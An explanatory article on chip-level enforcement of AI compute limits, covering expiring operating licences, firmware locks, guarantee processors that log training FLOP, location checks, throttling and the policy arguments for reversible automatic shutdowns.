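# Reversible automatic enforcement of AI compute limits through controls built into chips

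## AI chips, compute limits and the choice of response

A compute limit is a cap on the computation that may go into an AI model, or that a chip or cluster of chips may perform. Governments enforce most rules through people, who report breaches, investigate them and decide on penalties. Since early 2024, several researchers have proposed that the chips do part of the enforcing. Each chip would hold a digital permission that expires. The chip would then stop or slow drastically until its owner obtained a new permission.

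### The chips and the arithmetic

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so an accelerator performs many thousands of them at once. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation. Nvidia's H100, the example chip in most of this literature, performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats used for training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would take about 300 years to reach that threshold.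 A hundred thousand would take a little over a day at full speed, but several days in practice, because chips in a large cluster are idle much of the time while data moves between them.

That arithmetic is why frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable models, buy so many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one such developer using more than 100,000 H100s. It also notes that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

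Computation is also easier to limit than the data and algorithms a model needs, because chips can't be copied and sent across the world in minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual argument that computation has three properties data and algorithms lack. Regulators can detect large-scale computation because it needs buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, they can exclude people from it by controlling sales, and they can measure it. It also helps that the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI, and both depend on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave almost all other computing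 alone.

The count is only a proxy for what a model can do. According to Ansari, a developer can get round a threshold on training by improving an existing model with a small amount of further training, training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, or shifting computation from training to use. A more basic weakness is that the EU rule depends on figures that developers report themselves, as did a US reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari finds that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical means of checking these figures, and much of the interest in hardware controls comes from that gap.

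### Firmware and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a chip that controls how it starts and runs. It works underneath the operating system, so a restriction placed there applies whatever program the owner runs. Because an owner might try to install different firmware, many chips refuse to start unless their firmware comes from the manufacturer, a check called secure boot. Some also refuse to go back to older versions. According to Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 does both. Petrie also cites Nvidia's 2021 restriction of cryptocurrency mining on its hardware as a loose commercial precedent. A check for a valid permission would probably be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to tell one kind of work from another.

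A digital signature lets a chip tell genuine firmware, or a genuine permission, from a forgery. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. A chip that stores the signer's public key can therefore verify a permission without an internet connection. In this field, a signed permission that expires is called an operating licence, and the company, government or group of states that holds the private key is called the licence issuer. Petrie's example licence is a small file containing a number that identifies one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, about a week of running on an H100. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who stole it could write licences for any chip in the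 scheme.

### What to do about a breach

If a developer uses more computation than the rules allow, or chips turn up in a country where they are prohibited, the mildest response is to report it. A report-only system passes information to people and cannot itself restrict the chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is one example. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026). If an audit finds that chips are missing, officials and the company have to decide what to do.

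The opposite extreme is an autonomous system authorised to end the breach by any means that work. It might break into the data centre's network, cut off the electricity, send armed drones, or put pressure on the operator's other business until the operator gave in. None of the chip designs described here includes anything like this. But a chip that shuts itself down also acts without waiting for a person, so someone who distrusts machines acting alone will want to know how it differs from such a system.

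A set of restrictions on what the chip may do separates them. The action is narrow, meaning that it affects only the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, suggests that a chip carried into an unauthorised area should deactivate itself or limit its own functions. It would not act on the smuggler, the building or the network. "Narrow" here describes the reach of a single chip, and narrow actions can add up. Petrie envisages that regulators who discovered a very dangerous capability in a frontier model could hold back licences more generally, which would have a very broad effect if they did so for every chip in a country.

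The action is also automatic, since nobody reviews the particular case and decides at that moment to stop the chip. Petrie's chip counts down its allowance as it works and halts at zero unless it finds another valid licence. People made their decisions earlier, when they wrote the rule, set the size of the allowance, and signed the next licence or declined to. Because the chip stops by default, an issuer can stop it by not issuing another licence. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that halts a train when the driver lets go.

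Finally, the action is reversible because a new permission restores the chip. Under a scheme that researchers at RAND, the American research organisation, described in 2024, a GPU whose licence had expired would fall back to 1% of its computing performance until it received a fresh licence. Ansari reports that RAND compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in their processors. Hardware enforcement is not always reversible, and some designs include both reversible and permanent responses. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), describes a design in which a chip that missed a required update would stop working until it received one. If the chip detected someone prising open its enclosure, it would wipe its secrets and blow a large number of microscopic fuses,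 permanently disabling itself. This tamper response is narrow and automatic, but it falls outside the middle option as defined here because it is irreversible.

Enforcement is reversible for the chip, but not for everything that depended on it. A new licence restores the processor's speed, but the customer has still lost the days spent waiting for it.

### A short history of the idea

The proposals grew out of export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it later asked for technical proposals that might help with enforcement, partly because of smuggling. Rules about who may buy a chip have little effect once it has left the warehouse.

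In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, the first full treatment of the idea. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS argued that much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to confirm that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. But these commercial versions mostly do not have to withstand attacks by a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them, counting from the day they commit engineers to the work.

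RAND's paper on hardware-enabled governance, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, came out in the same year. It divided the licensing scheme into parts that later authors have kept: a licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttling action for when the allowance runs out. It did not settle what the meter should count. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the candidates included elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moved to memory.

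Petrie's firmware design followed in April 2024 and was intended mainly for fast deployment. Petrie chose to count clock cycles because every AI chip can already do so, and aimed only to switch chips on or off. A proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, so a firmware update could reach new chips, and some already sold, within a year. Hardware with better protection would follow two to four years later and could read the same licences. The faster schedule meant weaker security. Petrie accepted that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the lock on a given chip, but relied on the attack being hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

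The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, was a more ambitious plan. In the interim report of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed sealing each AI chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor, which later versions call a guarantee processor. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could enforce changeable rules, such as a ceiling on the total FLOP of a training run. By contrast, Petrie's firmware could only grant or refuse an allowance of running time. CNAS had written mainly for the US government, while flexHEG was intended for an agreement among rival states, with new rules taking effect only after an agreed number of the parties had signed them. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, commissioned a three-part report that followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees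 for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general case, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the remaining part covers international governance.

Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. The interim report mentioned work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, but its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and rated off-switches built into chips as requiring further research and development, a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the same technical grade to remote disablement, in which an issuer stops a particular chip by refusing to renew its licence, but called it politically speculative because many states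 would not accept a switch that someone else controls.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any AI chip on sale requires a government licence to operate. The closest proposal in American politics comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, who intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress has instead been considering the Chip Security Act, which is about locating chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill's draft text as avoiding any suggestion of mandatory kill switches. Some commercial products unlock processor features for a fee, but customers choose to buy them.

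The cases for and against these chips have to rest on designs, experience with related technology, and argument. A chip that acts without waiting for anyone can act fast, but it can also make a mistake before anyone notices. Defenders of reversible automatic enforcement accept that risk because a new licence can undo the shutdown. Does limiting automatic action to reversible steps keep its speed and remove most of its danger?

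## How a chip stops when its permission runs out

Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner decides what information reaches it. An owner who expects the issuer to send a shutdown signal can filter the network traffic or disconnect the machine from the internet, and a smuggler can run the chip in a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that the issuer may not know where the chip is.

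The detailed licensing designs all make a chip stop unless someone renews its permission, because the owner then gains nothing by blocking a licence. If a chip needs a message to keep running, cutting it off only makes it stop sooner.

A broken cable or a fault in the issuer's computers can also stop chips, just as a refusal would, even when their owner has done nothing wrong. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and planning other ways to deliver it, such as satellite links or a storage device that someone carries to the data centre. An attacker could do more harm by destroying every copy of the issuer's private key. Nobody could then sign another licence, and every chip in the scheme would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Longer licences make an accidental shutdown less likely, but they also let an owner who has broken the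 rules go on computing for longer.

### One licence from request to expiry

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's arithmetic circuits. Each block performs a simple job that the chip cannot do without. It also stores a usage allowance, a number representing how much more work the block will allow.

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, or nonce, which it will use only once.
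2. The chip gathers the nonces from its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the licence issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key and returns the licences to the owner.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine and the nonce is the current one, the block adds the amount granted to its allowance.
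5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job until another valid licence arrives.

Suppose each licence gives the chip two days of running time, and the owner applies for the next one when one day is left. If the issuer refuses, the chip runs for one more day and then stops. Unused time adds up, so an issuer that signed licences faster than the chip used them would let the owner build up a reserve.

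The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A copy of last week's licence fails because it matches last week's nonce, not the current one. Nonces are long enough that an accidental repeat is very unlikely. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched an old one would still be around 1 in 10^25.

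A block's job can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks could do part of the chip's addition. When the allowances run out, data stops moving correctly through the chip and the chip's results become useless. The chip has no central off-switch to disconnect, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

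Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. A compact published design does this with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

The other costs are harder to put a number on. Thousands of extra circuits complicate the physical layout of a chip, and a design flaw in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre would need the issuer's approval to restart after maintenance. And the nonces have to leave the building. Petrie puts the outgoing data at around 10 kilobytes, which is tiny, but operators who isolate their machines from the internet may object to sending out anything at all. (Ten thousand nonces of 128 bits would come to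 160 kilobytes, so the lower figure seems to assume about a thousand blocks.)

Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block on one chip, so that a single weakness would not unlock all of them. One type replaces the random nonce with a counter made of microscopic one-time switches, and 2,000 of these would cover daily licences for five years. Another type uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer keeps a copy. Each request lists 50 random positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. Because every licence reveals some of the secret, these blocks would be renewed only about once a month. After five years, an owner who had kept every licence would know at most half of the secret. To forge the next one, the owner would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits, which would take about 34 million guesses, or a year if the block allowed one guess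 per second.

### Firmware locks and throttled chips

Petrie's earlier design, the 2024 firmware lock, does the same job without new circuitry. The firmware records each licence's serial number and then accepts only higher ones, to prevent an owner from using a licence twice.

In this scheme the issuer can sign licences in advance, because they don't depend on a fresh nonce. The owner of an isolated data centre could apply by email and load several licences at once. But an owner who saved up licences could keep running the chips long after the issuer stopped signing. Petrie proposes that the issuer require signed evidence from each chip that it has used its old licences before granting more.

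The chip must also record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover weekly licences for less than two years. Petrie therefore suggests larger and less frequent allowances. On chips with no suitable memory, the firmware could generate a random request at every start-up and wait for a signed reply, much as the 2025 design does.

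Both of Petrie's designs halt the chip, while RAND's scheme slows it to about 1% of its normal performance. According to O'Gara and colleagues, throttling could also restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. The effect also depends on what the licence counts. Counting data moved between chips would mainly affect models that run across many chips, whereas counting clock cycles would affect every user equally.

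A chip limited to 1% of its speed is almost useless to a small owner, but a large cluster of such chips still has useful computing power. A hundred thousand throttled H100s would together be as fast as a thousand unthrottled ones. They could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, or somewhat longer in practice. The rules mainly target the biggest developers, and a 1% limit would severely delay them but not quite stop them.

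*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues, by contrast, that switching off a whole chip is usually too drastic. Many threats don't require a complete halt, and a shutdown also interrupts unrelated work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that can slow AI work by continuously adjustable amounts, using controls that the AI model running on the chip cannot reach. An issuer with weak evidence could then impose a mild slowdown, which would harm the owner less if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

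RAND compares its scheme to a commercial product, Intel On Demand, but that comparison now looks less encouraging. Intel has been phasing the programme out, according to 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program*, which cites the archiving of the programme's public code in November 2025. The product still showed that such a lock can work, but it is weaker evidence that customers will accept one.

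### Counting the computation behind a model

A licence meter measures the use of one chip. It cannot show how much computation went into a model, because a large training run looks like ordinary multiplication on each chip involved. Enforcing a limit on total FLOP requires records that follow the data from chip to chip. Keeping those records is the main function of the guarantee processor, the auditable second processor that flexHEG designs seal in with each AI chip.

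All of the AI chip's data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, so the processor can check them without relying on the chip's internal workings. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, which connects a server's chips to the rest of a cluster. The controller is already on the main route between servers, and data centres can replace it with another company's version, as Amazon has done.

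Counting starts when the operator switches every AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor then gives its chip a new session number and sets that session's count to zero. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds up the chip's FLOP, using its built-in performance counters, the instructions it receives or an estimate from its power consumption. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data, along with the FLOP performed in each session.

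The receiving guarantee processor merges that log with its own. Where both logs contain the same session, it keeps the larger figure. The computation behind a result is then the sum over all sessions *s*:

total FLOP = Σₛ max(own figure for *s*, received figure for *s*)

Keeping the sessions separate prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate sessions, the merged log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

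The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is practical given that AI chips routinely send one another gigabytes. When a finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor can sign a receipt for the FLOP used to train it. Petrie and colleagues describe how the processors could combine detailed receipts into a simpler one showing only that training used less than a certain amount. A regulator could then check compliance without learning the exact figure or how the developer trained the model.

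The total is deliberately cautious, counting everything a chip has done in its current session, whether or not that work improved the model. However, Petrie and Aarne note that if a chip generates many attempts at a piece of training data and sends on only the good ones, the total may leave out the work spent on the discarded attempts.

### Rules that the chip applies itself

Once a guarantee processor can verify a claim, it can usually enforce a rule about it. For a compute limit, it blocks any operation that would push a training run over the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and two groups of chips have used 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP on two half-trained models. Both models are within the limit, but merging them would produce a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the guarantee processors would block the merge. Each group could still keep training its own model up to the limit.

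A developer could get round this by taking a partly trained model out of the system and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data, with its count reset to zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and certify where it came from. Otherwise, the guarantee processor could accept a large quantity of data only after a long delay, using a timestamped digital fingerprint to prove the data's age. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the log would record them so that they could not accumulate unnoticed.

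Rules could cover more than FLOP. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a ruleset might require automated safety tests at intervals during training, or prevent the chip from sending large models to any device without a guarantee processor. But a chip cannot detect some things from the arithmetic it performs, such as whether someone using a model to search for flaws in a computer system intends to repair them or exploit them.

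This was one reason for moving away from the original flexHEG idea. David Dalrymple, who conceived it, imagined chips that enforced an agreed ruleset on their own and reported nothing, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, came to think this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody can yet define many of the relevant safety properties precisely enough to check them automatically, and few governments would trust the locks without occasional inspections.

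Rulesets also have to change, and an owner could decline an update that made the rules stricter. Petrie and Aarne again use licences to address this. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if its firmware is older than that or if its licence has expired. If licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

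Measuring those three months requires a secure clock. If the chip only counted clock cycles, an owner could leave it idle and save the allowance for later. Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way links that could deliver frequent licences without letting any data out. A diode would suit licences that the issuer signs in advance but would not be enough for Petrie's embedded blocks, which have to send out a nonce each time.

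### Location restrictions and what keeps running

A location restriction works much like a licence that expires very quickly. The chip exchanges messages with a trusted server in a known place, and the delay roughly indicates the distance between them. The chip switches to a restricted mode if the exchange does not confirm that it is in a permitted area, including when the owner blocks the exchange.

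Delaying the replies doesn't help the owner either, because it makes the chip appear farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a prohibited location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. But ordinary network congestion also delays replies, so this rule would sometimes restrict chips that had never moved. The researchers list false alarms among the unsolved problems, along with how to check chips in data centres that have no internet connection.

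If chips identify themselves when they contact the servers, whoever runs the servers can also shut down an individual chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips make contact anonymously and accept confirmation from servers belonging to several states.

Because of the same concern about power, they proposed a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computation that stays permitted after a licence or a full ruleset expires. They compare it to a bill of rights for chip owners. One version would permit any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous. The guarantee processors would have to confirm which chips belonged to the cluster and that its outside connection was too slow for it to work as part of a larger one.

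A limit on cluster size avoids the problem with RAND's 1%, which is that an owner of 100,000 chips keeps a great deal of computing power even if each chip keeps only a small fraction of its speed. Under a cluster limit, chips may run only in small, isolated clusters, and the owner cannot combine these for one large training run as long as the isolation works.

Another version would permit particular jobs at any scale. Authorities could sign a specific AI model with specific safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, to mark it as always allowed. If they did this for the most popular models, many chips that only serve those models to users might never need an operating licence. Developers would apply for one to train something new.

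The weakness of a baseline is that nobody can revoke it. If someone finds a security flaw in it, the issuer cannot force owners to install a fix, because the baseline is meant to put these permissions beyond the issuer's control. A model that seemed harmless when the authorities signed it may also turn out to be dangerous later. Petrie and Aarne think the right level is difficult to choose. A generous baseline would leave little for the licence to control, and a very low one would protect owners hardly more than having none.

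### Who or what decides that there is a violation

These designs stop a chip in three ways. Under lapse by default, the chip detects only that its allowance is at zero, and nobody has to allege a violation. Under a rule applied on the chip, the guarantee processor compares the chip's activity with a ruleset people wrote earlier. In remote disablement, people at the issuer decide to withhold a licence from a chosen chip, usually because of something the chip could not detect. CNAS's examples are an owner who acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement and a user who refuses to take part in a legally required check.

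| Automatic action | Who or what decides that there is a violation | What stops | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse by default | Nobody has to; the chip detects only that it has no valid permission | All work on the chip, all but about 1% of its speed, or everything outside the baseline ruleset, depending on the design | A new licence |
| Rule applied on the chip | The guarantee processor, using a ruleset that people have approved | The operation that would break the rule; permitted work can continue | Changing the job so that it complies, or an authorised change to the ruleset |
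| Licence withheld from a chosen chip | People at the licence issuer, often using evidence from outside the chip | The same as under lapse by default, but only for the chosen chip and only after its current allowance runs out | A decision by the issuer to resume, followed by a new licence |

Withholding a licence uses the same mechanism as lapse by default, and the chip responds in the same way, so an owner whose chips have stopped may need to ask the issuer whether it refused the renewal or the licence failed to arrive. A location restriction can fall into either of the last two rows. It is a rule applied on the chip if the servers answer every chip, and remote disablement if their operator ignores a particular one.

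A rule on the chip applies to everyone who uses the same ruleset, so a badly written rule would block legitimate work for all of them. An issuer can withhold a licence in response to misconduct that no chip could detect, but could also do so to punish a particular owner for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of parties that must sign a licence or a new rule therefore matters a great deal.

### How close the designs are to use

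The estimates depend mainly on how much of the chip has to change. Petrie's firmware lock is the quickest, at up to a year, if the manufacturer cooperates and the chips already have the necessary security features. Owners of existing chips would also have to install it. Where the law could not compel them, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

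*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about chips already in use, finding that licensing does not exist on current hardware and cannot be added to chips that lack certain firmware. Many types of deployed chip would therefore stay outside the scheme for the rest of their useful lives.

Petrie gives no date for embedded security blocks but says that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace existing hardware. In the closest published estimate, CNAS estimated that a hardened security module would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari reports that CNAS allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

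Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor would take two to four years if engineers can add it through a firmware update or by replacing a component such as the network interface controller. They estimate that building it into the chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation is no longer useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would take over between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The calculation assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has in recent years. If growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer.

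Petrie and Aarne originally wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Only a firmware lock could now come close to that date. Ansari's grades from April 2026 support this. Guarantee processors, on-chip FLOP counting and embedded off-switches all require further research and development. Ansari considers licensing achievable in the near term if it builds on existing commercial security features, but not if it must withstand a government with physical access to the chips. Ansari also grades software-based location checks as near-term.

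Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and the software may now take less time. Petrie and colleagues hoped that better AI programming tools would make the checks cheaper to keep up to date, and the tools have since improved a great deal. They do much less to shorten the wait for older chips to fall out of use, which makes up about half or more of the time in the longer estimates.

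## The case for automatic enforcement limited to reversible steps

Chip locks would take years to reach most of the world's AI chips, so their supporters want work to start long before anyone needs to switch a chip off. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the broadest version of this argument. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and believe that AI development on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want governments to halt frontier development together, perhaps for decades, but accept that there isn't enough political support for this yet. For now, they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building what they call an off switch. This would combine laws, institutions, monitoring and technology, with chip locks as one possible component. They think people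 who doubt the extinction risk should still support it, because the same powers would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

CNAS likewise argues that governments could require the locks on new chips without using them immediately. In Petrie's example, governments might suddenly need the locks because a leading developer discovers that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. A government that only then began designing a lock would be several years too late.

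No single work sets out the case for automatic action limited to reversible steps. The case has to be put together from arguments in these works for chip locks in general. Some of these arguments apply better to fixed rules than to licences.

### Preventing violations instead of punishing them

Fining a developer after an offence is often good enough, but a forbidden training run leaves behind a model that the developer can keep and copy, or that a thief can steal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcement to tax collection. Employers withhold payroll tax before they pay their workers, whereas a tax office that discovers an underpayment has to pursue the money. A chip that halts a training run just before it exceeds its limit works like withholding, while seizing chips or fining a data centre afterwards is like pursuing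 unpaid tax. Petrie and colleagues see the same basic advantage in on-chip rules, which "directly prevent violations" without anyone having to identify and punish violators.

Locks could also make international agreements last longer. If an agreement relies only on reports, a government that abandons it can use all its chips at full capacity for forbidden work the same day. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that under a shared ruleset no state could rewrite the rules governing its own chips. A state with its own chip industry could still leave the agreement by making chips without locks, but that would take time, and other states could respond.

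Even so, Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than a shared ruleset. Suppose one state secretly found a way to unlock its chips. Under a verification agreement, the others could drop their own limits as soon as they noticed. Under a shared ruleset, the other states' chips would still be locked, and the cheating state could build up a lead while they looked for a way to unlock them.

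### Reaching people whom threats do not deter

Petrie and colleagues want enforcement on the chip for cases where "conventional deterrence fails", such as terrorist groups that don't care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Aarne and Petrie add that the people most likely to use AI maliciously are also the least likely to give in to sanctions or diplomatic pressure. If such a group obtained report-only chips, it could stop the reports and keep using the chips. A licensed chip would stop working once its licence ran out, and a chip with a ruleset would keep blocking forbidden work wherever it was.

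States could pose a similar problem, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. A government that had agreed to report on its chips might claim to have lost some and then use them in a secret data centre. Since chips do sometimes go missing, other states could not be sure it was lying. Withholding licences from the missing chips would remove the benefit of the lie and help a government that really had lost chips to regain the others' trust. But this only works if the government that reported the loss cannot sign licences by itself, because otherwise it could renew them in secret. Petrie and colleagues note that proving nobody has issued a licence is harder than proving somebody has.

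The locks would not stop every malicious user. A chip cannot detect a user's intentions, so Aarne and Petrie suggest cruder rules, such as allowing only approved models with their safeguards switched on, or blocking certain kinds of risky biological data. Some groups would also get chips without locks. The argument is strongest for large training runs, which need more chips than a small group could easily collect unnoticed.

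### Watching owners less

If chips block forbidden work themselves, inspectors need less information about where the chips are, who owns them and what they are doing. Aarne and Petrie think that under a mature ruleset, most of the world's AI computing might go untracked and uninspected. CNAS argues that its scheme needs no secret monitoring of users, and that properly tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for physical inspections.

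CNAS also expects the locks to allow looser trade restrictions. Export controls have to cover many harmless customers because officials can do little about a chip once someone has resold or smuggled it. If officials could stop the chips of a particular user who broke the rules, they could focus the controls on such users and let companies sell to more of the others. CNAS proposed that the US government promise chip companies better access to export markets if they installed the security features, such as easier approval of sales to lower-risk customers in China.

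The privacy argument is much stronger for fixed rules than for licences. A rule can apply to every chip without anyone watching the owners, but an issuer who withholds a licence over misconduct must first learn of the misconduct and work out which chips to stop. Even fixed rules would need occasional inspections at first, and CNAS also proposes tracking who owns data-centre AI chips. Most of the privacy gain therefore depends on hardware that nobody has built yet.

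### Acting only on chips

A lock affects only the chip it is built into. Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude personal devices, so that a mistake or abuse could not disable someone's phone.

This restraint matters more when the alternative is force. Barnett and Scher consider a future in which great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They rate the risk of war as high in that future and low in one with an off switch followed by a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low one assumes that governments manage to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest a less explosive version of the sabotage threat, in which rival blocs give each other the power to withhold operating licences. A state falling behind could then press the leader to slow down or share its technology without attacking anything.

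A bloc that withheld licences could still disable much of another bloc's AI computing, and the economic damage might be as great as that from a successful cyberattack. But it could restore that computing the next day by signing new licences, whereas a bombed data centre might take years to rebuild.

### When a wrongful stop is worth the risk

An issuer who stops the wrong chip can correct the mistake by issuing a new licence, which restarts the chip. Barnett and Scher warn that false alarms could be harmful, and leave open how to balance them against missed dangers. A small model shows how this balance depends on the harm a mistake does.

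Suppose an issuer suspects that a group of chips is breaking the rules. Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, *H* the harm that a stop would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the stop if it isn't. On average, stopping the chips averts harm worth *pH* and causes wrongful losses of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

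If *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 100, the issuer should act only when the probability is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If a quick renewal cuts *C* to 1, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An issuer that puts the probability at 2% should keep investigating in the first case and stop the chips immediately in the second. This is the best argument for letting issuers use reversible enforcement quickly and on weak evidence, particularly if the harm could happen during the investigation.

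A lower threshold also means many more wrongful stops. The table shows a hypothetical year in which an issuer receives 11,100 alarms of varying quality.

| Quality of the alarm | Number of alarms | Chance that each is real | Real violations | False alarms | Stop if *C* = 100? | Stop if *C* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 | No | Yes |
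| Weak | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 9,980 | No | Yes |

When each wrongful stop causes 100 units of harm, the issuer acts only on the strong alarms. It catches 20 violations, averting 20,000 units of harm, and makes 80 wrongful stops, which cause 8,000. When each wrongful stop causes 1 unit of harm, the issuer acts on every alarm. It catches all 60 violations, averting 60,000 units of harm, and makes 11,040 wrongful stops, which cause 11,040. The net benefit rises from 12,000 to 48,960, even though 138 times as many innocent owners are affected.

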